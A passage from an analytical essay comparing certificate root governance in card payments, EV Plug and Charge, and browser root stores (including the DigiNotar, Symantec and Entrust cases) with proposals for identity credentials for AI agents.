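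Hubject was running a commercial root for Europe's charging market while others were still planning theirs. Its owners include BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the energy company EnBW. A rival carmaker or charging company that joins this root therefore accepts terms from a company its competitors own.

The SAE consortium's policy authority tests roots and puts them on the trust list, but other companies run them. Suppliers can read the requirements and apply, and the Joint Office of Energy and Transportation (2024) described the aim as a competitive market. The separation is incomplete, though. General Motors and Tesla run roots on the test list, and Mobility Engineering Tech's *Key ‘Plug and Charge’ Agreement Could Eliminate EV Charging-Payment Headaches* lists both as consortium members. DigiCert runs another root on the test list, and McAllister writes that DigiCert and a partner, Eonti,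 drafted the consortium's original certificate policy. An industry needs such expertise to write workable rules, but a new supplier would have reason to want outside oversight.

On the web, browser makers govern roots that mostly belong to other companies. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a root store, the list of roots that their software trusts. The CA/Browser Forum sets minimum rules, and each browser maker can add its own. *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a root to offer Chrome's users more value than risk, and lets Google act "at its sole discretion". Mozilla changes its policy only after public consultation and lets certification authorities appeal its decisions. Google also runs a certification authority that competes with those it judges, although that authority's roots need the other browser makers' approval too.

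| Arrangement | Who runs the roots | Who sets the rules | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card schemes | Each scheme | The scheme, with EMVCo's common specifications | Payment and competition regulators |
| Hubject's charging root | Hubject | Hubject | Competing roots and competition law |
| SAE consortium | Several companies | The consortium's policy authority | Published requirements |
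| Web browsers | Certification authorities | The CA/Browser Forum and each browser maker | Public discussion and other browser makers |

### Getting into a root store

Admission to a browser's root store is partly public. In April 2026, the root programs opened a six-week discussion of applications from SECOM, a Japanese authority. Anyone could raise concerns, and SECOM had to answer them. But Wilson (2026) cautions in *Public Discussion of SECOM's Root Inclusion Requests* that the public record may not fully explain a browser maker's decision.

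If Google publishes a new policy while reviewing an application, the applicant must check its compliance again and resubmit.

Browser makers rely on outside auditors, but an audit can miss a great deal. The Dutch authority DigiNotar had passed its audits before an intruder took over its systems in 2011. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) says that ordinary audit reports give only a limited view of an authority's controls and how the auditor tested them. For audit periods starting on or after July 1, 2027, Mozilla will require a more detailed report from authorities that issue website certificates.

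### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

An intruder entered DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that worked for any Google site. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19. It revoked the false certificates it had found but missed the Google one, and it told neither the public nor the browser makers.

In late August, an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites could use. Investigators later counted about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, whose users had encountered the false certificate. Whoever controlled their connections could have read their email. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's roots within days. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for its own services, took over the company's operations, and DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

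Symantec's problems came from poor control over its own staff and partners. In 2015, Google found in public certificate logs that Symantec employees had created test certificates for Google's domains without permission. In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper certificates in the logs. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec replied that only 127 of them were improper. Google's figure counted all the certificates those partners had issued, and a certificate from a badly supervised partner may still be accurate.

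Nobody found an attack that used these certificates. Symantec was one of the largest authorities, so removing its roots at once would have broken many websites. Chrome instead rejected Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October, and customers had to replace them. Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017.

Entrust lost its place as a trusted authority because it was slow to correct mistakes. In March 2024, it reported that more than 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. Entrust at first resisted revoking them because the omission put nobody at risk. Other incident reports, which authorities must publish, showed similar delays. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, and later set the cutoff at November 11. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust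 CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, called the decision "firm" but left Entrust a chance to regain trust. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in early 2025.

There is a case for removing Entrust, although removal can look out of proportion because its mistakes had no known victims. An authority that takes weeks to withdraw harmless certificates may be just as slow after a theft. Browser makers also have few milder penalties. They can't fine an authority, and if they never removed one for missing deadlines, authorities would have little reason to meet them.

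### Removals in 2025 and 2026

Google again cited a pattern of failures when it decided to stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) lists compliance failures and broken promises to improve among the reasons, but no break-in. Google gave notice on May 30, 2025, two months before the July 31 cutoff, and certificates issued before the cutoff remained valid. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) treats the case as another example of authorities that don't learn from others' removals.

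Even an orderly removal can create a lot of work for people who did nothing wrong. Mozilla had its own plan to stop trusting an older Chunghwa root for websites. According to Mozilla's *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*, Taiwan's digital ministry was arranging about 12,000 new certificates for government sites, with a second supplier as a backup. Mozilla considered delaying the removal, but not beyond August 1, 2025.

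Google now requires each root in Chrome's store to serve only website certificates, a rule that took effect for existing roots on June 15, 2026. The change caused problems that year for Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority whose root also covered seven subordinate authorities that did other work, such as timestamping documents. None of the seven had ever issued a website certificate.

The incident report *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026) shows that the company twice confirmed it would comply but never turned its migration plans into a plan to meet the deadline. On July 10, Google told the company that Chrome would reject new certificates under the root after September 30. Firmaprofesional accepted this, moved its website certificates to DigiCert's platform by the end of August, and decided to ask browser makers to remove the root. It then still had 948 unexpired certificates, which Chrome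 would continue to accept.

Large authorities face the same rules but have other roots they can use instead. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) told customers that Chrome would drop three DigiCert roots on July 1 because they weren't dedicated to websites. Google will also limit each authority to two roots from September 2027, so DigiCert scheduled a move to newer roots for November 2026.

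Many removals are routine. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (Wilson, 2026) lists 14 roots for complete removal from Mozilla's store, because of their age or at their owners' request. Mozilla also planned to stop trusting two former Entrust roots, now owned by Sectigo, for websites.

Google's rules also cover certificate authorities' documents. In *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026), Let's Encrypt reported its own failure to include a required statement that it follows Chrome's policy.

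Removals also tend to concentrate the market. DigiCert took over Symantec's certificate business, and Sectigo bought Entrust's. DigiCert also now issues Firmaprofesional's website certificates. Strict rules may make each remaining authority safer, but they leave websites dependent on fewer authorities.

### How public logs changed detection

The false Google certificate from DigiNotar was in existence for about seven weeks before anyone reported it publicly. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google engineers developed after such incidents, makes a secret certificate much harder to use:

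1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry.
3. The authority includes the timestamps in the final certificate.
4. Chrome checks for the timestamps and rejects a certificate that doesn't have enough of them.
5. Domain owners, or monitoring services they hire, search the logs for certificates they never requested.

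A tree of hashes exposes a log operator who deletes or changes an entry. In a toy version, each certificate has a number. To combine two numbers, the log adds three times the left one to five times the right one and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the log contains certificates 12, 40, 7 and 61. The left pair gives 3 × 12 + 5 × 40 = 236, which leaves 42, and the right pair gives 3 × 7 + 5 × 61 = 326, which leaves 35. Combining 42 and 35 gives 301, which leaves 10. The operator signs and publishes this top number.

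If the operator later replaced certificate 7 with certificate 8, the top number would change to 25, and anyone who had kept the signed 10 could prove that the log had changed. A browser or auditor needs only the numbers 61 and 42 to check that certificate 7 is in the log, because it can calculate 35 and then 10 from them. In a real log with a million entries, about 20 numbers are enough.

Google extended the logging requirement to all types of website certificates in April 2018. An intruder like the one who breached DigiNotar would now have to log the false certificate, where Google could see it, or use one that Chrome rejects. The logs' timestamps also make removals enforceable. An authority facing a cutoff could backdate a new certificate, as the Chinese authority WoSign once did to evade a ban on an outdated hash function, but it couldn't backdate the timestamp from an independent log.

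The logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and they help only if somebody checks them. They also publish names that companies may want to keep private. DigiCert used to leave certificates out of the logs when customers asked, but it planned to log all new public ones from June 1, 2026. Chrome's logging requirement covers only certificates from roots it trusts by default (DeBlasio, 2026, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*). A company's private authority for its agents could therefore issue certificates without any public record.

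### ElaadNL's market rules for charging

Public logs expose improper certificates, but not unfair terms or a refusal to admit a competitor. Driessen and Klapwijk of ElaadNL argue that charging needs market rules for this reason.

Their argument starts with the carmaker, which chooses the roots its cars trust. Stations need a certificate under one of those roots, and mobility service providers need the car's provisioning certificate from the carmaker. With an ordinary charging card, a driver could choose any provider without involving the carmaker. Carmakers increasingly sell charging contracts or run stations themselves, so they control something their competitors need. Dutch drivers keep a car for four years on average, which makes it hard to escape a bad choice of provider.

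Carmakers also have a reason to be open, because drivers want to charge in as many places as possible. Driessen and Klapwijk acknowledge this, and report that some companies oppose connecting the certificate systems because it would hurt their business. But they don't document a case in which a root authority refused a competitor. The Dutch grid operators that own ElaadNL also have an interest in open access, because they want data from cars to manage electricity demand. The argument is therefore plausible, but it rests mainly on incentives.

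Driessen and Klapwijk propose 53 market rules, including these:

- A root authority must serve any station operator, provider or carmaker that meets its published security requirements.
- It may not add requirements unrelated to security.
- Carmakers must offer all providers the same terms for installing a contract in a car.
- A new car may come with a charging contract only if the buyer explicitly agrees.
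- Root authorities must support connections with other certificate systems.

An independent European authority would oversee admission, fees, service quality and auditors, and mediate disputes. CharIN had already included most of the rules in the terms for its own planned root, but not the rules for connecting different systems. In *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) for EV Charging*, ChargeUp Europe, an association of charging companies, similarly called for several roots under neutral governance, with a framework that could become part of EU law.

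The EU now requires ISO 15118 at new public charging points, but there is no sign that it has created the independent authority or made the market rules binding. Its charging regulation, which took effect in April 2024, requires station operators that offer automatic authentication to let drivers decline it and pay another way. This protects drivers whose cars won't accept a particular provider's contract, but it doesn't help the provider get its contract into the car.

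One model for the missing governance is Europe's certificate policy for connected vehicles, which exchange safety messages with one another and with roadside equipment. The policy gives separate roles to a policy authority, a trust list manager and accredited auditors.

### Who could run roots for agents

No single organization governs a root that agents and relying parties generally share. Several kinds of organization could do so, or could run a registry with the same effect, and each has a conflict of interest:

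| Candidate | What it could build on | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Payment schemes | Existing contracts with banks and merchants | They earn fees from card payments and could favor agents that use cards |
| Cloud and network companies | Systems that already host agents or filter web traffic | They sell services to agent operators, or tools that block and charge agents |
| AI developers | Knowledge of the models and how operators use them | They run agents that compete with those they would admit |
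| Standards bodies | Public procedures and no agents of their own | They depend on members, and large companies can send more people |
| Governments | Company registers and the power to enforce rules | They could monitor users or exclude foreign operators |

Visa already has this power over its own directory of agents. A company can also fall into several categories. Google has a browser, a certification authority, a cloud business and AI agents, and it created AP2, so its decisions about an agent root could affect competitors in all of these markets.

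Governments have already intervened in browser trust decisions. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognize certain website certificates from authorities that European governments supervise. Security researchers objected that browsers might have to keep trusting an authority they would otherwise remove. The final law lets browser makers take precautions when they have well-founded security concerns, so the dispute is now about how much freedom that exception gives them.

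Published proposals for agents cover technology in more detail than governance. The FIDO Alliance's work on agent payments could give it a role like EMVCo's, in which it would set common standards but have no power over who joins a payment scheme. Sharif's draft for an agent certificate hierarchy requires log operators to be independent of the certificate authorities and recommends at least two logs in different jurisdictions. It also calls for separating the people who issue certificates from those who calculate trust scores.

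The draft's main sections don't explain who would own the root, how an organization would apply, or where it could appeal. The draft also excludes theft of the root key from its threat model, assuming the key stays on an isolated offline machine. Yet it requires the root authority to be able to revoke an organization's certificate within 60 seconds. Staff would need to be ready to use the offline key at any moment, or the authority would need a separate online key for revocations, which would also need protection.

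### The gatekeeping objection

Whoever controls admission could exclude competitors in the name of security. A hierarchy could also shut out newcomers without any bad intent. Under the scoring rules in Sharif's draft, for example, a new agent can earn up to 30 points for evidence about its identity and software, 15 for information about its model and 15 for checks on its code. The other 40 points depend on the organization's reputation and past behavior. An agent whose operator has neither can start with at most 60 points, too few for financial operations, which the draft reserves for agents with at least 80.

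The operator could gain up to two points for each successful operation. The draft recommends capping each relying party's effect on a score at 15 points, so the operator would need good reports from at least two, and these would have to be businesses willing to accept an agent that can't yet pay.

Supporters of a hierarchy reply that open admission rules and several competing roots can contain this power. The web provides some evidence for that. When Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates in 2015, most browsers didn't yet trust its root. IdenTrust, an established authority, signed a cross-certificate for it, so browsers accepted its certificates while its own root awaited admission. All the major root programs had admitted that root by 2018. A newcomer could enter the market and undercut existing authorities' prices, though it needed a competitor's help.

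Competition among root authorities doesn't limit the power of the companies that keep the trust lists. A website needs a certificate that all major browsers accept, so each major browser maker effectively has a veto over certificate authorities. For agents, the effect of having several lists would depend on which ones each hotel accepted. If every hotel accepted agents from either Visa's or Mastercard's list, an operator rejected by one could apply to the other. If half the hotels used only Visa's list and the other half only Mastercard's, the operator would need approval from both to reach them all.

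Agent roots would also need different rules for removal. Chrome limits the disruption by still accepting certificates issued before the cutoff, which can give a website months to find another supplier. With the one-hour default lifetime in Sharif's draft, the same rule would give an operator only an hour. The operator would need advance notice and time to appeal before the cutoff, unless a stolen key or ongoing fraud made immediate removal necessary.

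## Do the charging and card precedents carry over to agents?

The case for giving agents a shared certificate hierarchy, like those for cards and charging, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Card payments and Plug and Charge let businesses serve customers of companies they have never dealt with.
2. Both do this through shared root authorities and common rules.
3. A business that receives a request from an unfamiliar agent faces the same problem.
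4. Agents therefore need a similar structure.

Card payments clearly work this way on a large scale. There is less evidence for Plug and Charge, because few chargers in the Oxford study could offer it. Premise 3 needs the most testing, because agents may lack four conditions that helped cards and charging.

### Four conditions that helped cards and charging

A chip card keeps its private key in tamper-resistant hardware, so a thief usually has to take the card itself, and the customer can notice that it is missing. An agent is software and has no such protection by default, so anyone who can copy its files can also copy a key stored in them. Operators could keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing the key. But an intruder who controlled the operator's software could still use the module to sign messages, possibly for thousands of users, and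 no card or device would be missing to reveal the misuse.

Cards and cars also have a small, fixed set of actions. A card can approve a payment, decline it or refer it to the issuer, and a charging contract covers only charging. The companies involved could therefore agree in advance on what each message commits them to. A general-purpose agent has no such fixed set, because it may browse websites, write code or send messages in any order. An operator could give a booking assistant a fixed set by restricting it to searching, booking and paying through forms with fixed fields. A misled assistant could still choose badly within those limits.

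The bank that issues a card has checked the customer's identity and must pay for what it approves. This is still true when an agent pays with the card, so the card precedent already carries over to agent payments. For other actions, an agent operator could promise to cover losses its users cause, but it would want to know how much it might owe. A credit limit caps how much a bank can lose, and a car's battery size caps how much electricity it can take in one session. The loss from an agent leaking a company's customer records has no comparable limit. Operators could accept liability for actions with a bounded cost, but probably not for everything an agent might do.

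Of the two precedents, only card schemes fully meet this condition, because they also allocate losses among their members. Plug and Charge leaves this to agreements between companies. For agents, Visa's April 2026 rules cover card purchases, but no scheme covers the other things agents do. Businesses could create one, although hotels, pharmacies and recruiters would need different rules. An international scheme would also have to work under conflicting laws. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may violate China's rules on labeling AI-generated content.

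### SET, a certificate system for online shoppers

The card industry has tried to give certificates to software that makes payments on people's behalf. In the mid-1990s, Visa and Mastercard merged two competing projects into Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), with help from companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Netscape. Version 1.0 was ready in 1997.

SET had certificates for cardholders, merchants and payment gateways, which pass payment requests from merchants to the banks. Bella, Massacci and colleagues describe the hierarchy in *Formal Verification of Cardholder Registration in SET*. A single root authority stood above the card brands, each brand could have regional authorities below it, and the banks' authorities at the bottom dealt with customers. A cardholder's chain could therefore contain four certificates, compared with two for the booking assistant.

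A cardholder registered with wallet software on a home computer:

1. The wallet asked the bank's authority for its certificates and checked them.
2. The wallet sent the card number in encrypted form, and the authority used its first digits to choose the right registration form.
3. The cardholder filled in the form. The wallet created a key pair and sent the public key along with the answers.
4. The authority checked the card and the answers, then issued a certificate.

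The certificate contained a hash of the card number and a secret value instead of the cardholder's name, so a merchant couldn't identify the customer from it.

For each purchase, the wallet hashed the order and the payment instructions separately and signed the two hashes together. Suppose the hashes were 42 and 17. The merchant received the order, the number 17 and the signature. It could calculate 42 from the order and check the signature on "42, 17" without seeing the card number. The payment gateway received the payment instructions and the number 42, so it could make the same check without learning what the customer had bought. AP2's two mandates divide a purchase in much the same way.

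Weak cryptography doesn't explain what happened next. In *An Overview of the Verification of SET*, Bella, Massacci and Paulson checked SET's registration and purchase phases with a computer proof tool and found only minor flaws. But SET's documentation ran to more than 1,000 pages, and some options weakened the protection. For example, a merchant could get permission to receive card numbers or choose to accept payments without signatures.

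### Why SET failed

*The SET Approach to Net-Based Payments* (Clarke, 1996) identified two problems before SET launched. SET did nothing to protect the private keys on people's computers, and it didn't say who would bear losses. Existing card rules covered much of the liability, but Clarke feared that banks would hold cardholders responsible for anything signed with their keys, even if an intruder had taken over the computer.

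Trials exposed practical problems. *On your mark, get SET, wait!* (Roberts, 1998) describes one in which Chase Manhattan gave wallets to 25 bank employees, who used them to shop at Wal-Mart. The bank found that products could comply with the standard and still not work together. When a purchase failed, the fault might be in the wallet, the merchant's software, the payment gateway or the customer's modem, and the bank had no way to sort this out for the customer. A transaction could take up to 90 seconds.

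SSL, the predecessor of TLS, already encrypted card numbers on their way to a shop. A handful of retailers had completed hundreds of thousands of payments this way without a major breach. US law limited a cardholder's loss from fraud to $50, so customers had little reason to install a SET wallet, and shops had little reason to support SET until customers had wallets. The card schemes had indicated that merchants would pay lower fees for SET payments. But late in 1998, American Banker's *Electronic Commerce* reported that the schemes had changed some chargeback rules without lowering the fees. Denmark's payment company, by contrast, made SET practically compulsory for online purchases.

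SET had some later successes. American Banker's *Victories Overseas May Revive Set in U.S* describes growing use in Europe, and American Banker's *Set Protocol Gets 2d Look After Wave Of Web Breaches* reports new interest after thefts of card numbers from online shops. Visa also tried to make SET easier to use. Internet News' *Visa Offers Electronic Wallet Service to European Banks* describes a wallet that kept the security software on a server, so customers could pay from any device.

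These efforts didn't turn SET into the usual way to pay online. In *Failures of SET Implementation*, Jarupunphol and Mitchell thought such changes might help, but acknowledged that many people already considered SET dead. They blamed its difficult setup, slow transactions, high cost and lack of built-in browser support.

Most shops went on taking card numbers over SSL. The card schemes next tried 3-D Secure, which Visa began developing in 1999 using lessons from SET, according to Entersekt's *A history of 3-D Secure*. Customers no longer needed a certificate or a wallet. During a purchase, the bank asked for a password in a form within the shop's website. Visa also promised merchants that they would not be liable for payments authenticated this way, as eWeek's *Dueling Payment Systems* reported.

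Murdoch and Anderson, in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode*, considered 3-D Secure poorly designed because customers couldn't easily see who was asking for their password and banks could use the system to shift losses to customers. Visa's version still reached 250 million users, which Murdoch and Anderson credit to liability terms that earlier login systems had lacked. But 3-D Secure was also much easier to set up than SET, since many customers only had to choose a password while shopping. Comparing the two systems therefore can't show how much of 3-D Secure's success came from the liability terms.

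### Would agents have the same problems?

Agents would avoid some of the obstacles that SET faced:

| Obstacle for SET | Would agents face it? |
|---|---|
| Private keys on home computers | No, if operators keep the keys in hardware |
| Difficult registration | Less, because software can do most of it |
| Slow transactions | Probably not, because checking a signature now takes milliseconds |
| Products that don't work together | Yes |
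| Unclear responsibility for customer support | Yes |
| An easier method already in use | Yes, because an agent can often use the customer's login or saved card |
| Little reward for merchants | Yes, unless new rules reduce their losses |

Safer key storage would help, but SET failed even after Visa's server-based wallet moved the protocol's security software off shoppers' computers.

Agents can also fill in long registration forms without giving up, and workload identity systems can give each copy a credential automatically. This saves the operator effort, but the hotel still has to install software, decide which roots to trust and train staff to handle failures. If the hotel's system rejects a mandate, the guest may not know whether to call the hotel, the agent operator or the wallet provider, a problem Chase also had with SET.

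Supporters can also start with payments, where banks already answer for their customers and schemes have rules for many losses. SET also covered only card payments, so a narrow purpose doesn't guarantee adoption. But card networks can now build on the payment tokens and live approval they already operate, without asking shoppers to obtain certificates. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Mastercard's statement that all its European issuers can now handle its agent payments.

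An easier method could still win, as SSL did. Birch also cites Meta's figures for its Muse agent, which 10 million people in the United States downloaded in 40 days. Shopping was the most common use, and purchases averaged more than $200. Shops will have little reason to insist on signed mandates if they find that agents using customers' ordinary logins cause few losses.

### One general identity or separate credentials

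With a general agent identity, a hotel, a pharmacy and a bank would all accept the same credential. The operator would enrol once, and all three could learn of a revocation from the same source. Separate credentials would let each industry set its own rules, and a thief who stole the hotel credential couldn't use it at the pharmacy. But one task may involve several industries. To book a room abroad, an agent might need to pay and send a passport scan, and a payment credential would cover only the payment.

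*Background Paper on Electronic Authentication Technologies and Issues* (Baker and Yeo, 1999) distinguishes a party's identity from its attributes, such as its authority to do something. Identity matters when someone may have to answer for an action or when reputation counts. This suggests dividing the credentials the same way, because a company has the same identity at the hotel and the pharmacy, but an agent's authority depends on the task.

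Earlier attempts at a universal login give reason for caution. In *Can We Fix the Security Economics of Federated Authentication?*, Anderson observes that even one company never gets all its internal systems to accept the same login. OpenID, which let people use one account at many websites, had more than a billion accounts, but few sites accepted them. Anderson blames the incentives, because the companies that vouched for users accepted no liability and the sites gained little. The later OpenID Connect is now common, so sites may accept a login without a guarantee when a mistake would do them little harm, but a hotel that holds a room for an unknown agent has more to lose.

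Birch sees the opposite problem with separate credentials. A merchant can tell that an agent is registered with Visa or Mastercard, but registration doesn't provide portable, legally recognized proof of whom the agent acts for and what that party has authorized. Birch hopes that Europe's electronic identity system, eIDAS, can supply this proof, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the digital wallets eIDAS requires are meant for citizens, not agents.

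Griffin and colleagues propose using the Legal Entity Identifier, a global code for organizations, to identify the company behind an agent, and a separate "Agent Mandate Credential" to state what the agent may do. Several of them work for GLEIF, the foundation that manages the code, so they have an interest in its wider use. They warn that agents may work in groups on brief tasks, which could be difficult if an outside organization had to issue a new credential at every step. The proposal suits business purchases best. Most hotel guests have no Legal Entity Identifier, so the hotel would have to rely on the agent operator or a bank to vouch for the guest.

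### A narrower version of the argument

SET's failure also weakens the claim that shared roots made card payments possible between strangers. Online card payments grew without certificates for shoppers, because issuers could approve each payment and the schemes had rules for disputes. The argument from precedent is stronger in a revised form:

1. Card schemes let merchants accept customers of unfamiliar banks on a large scale, and Plug and Charge does the same for charging where companies have set it up.
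2. In card payments, live approval and the banks' agreed obligations do most of the work, while shared roots help terminals check cards.
3. An agent with a narrow task and an identified company behind it puts a business in a similar position.
4. For such tasks, agents need a common way to identify the responsible company, and rules on who pays for mistakes.

This version doesn't require all agents to share one root authority or one kind of credential, and it doesn't cover agents with open-ended tasks. A shared root could help a hospital find out which company runs an agent that requests patient records. But card payments offer no model for deciding what the agent may do with those records, or for covering a loss that nobody can estimate in advance.
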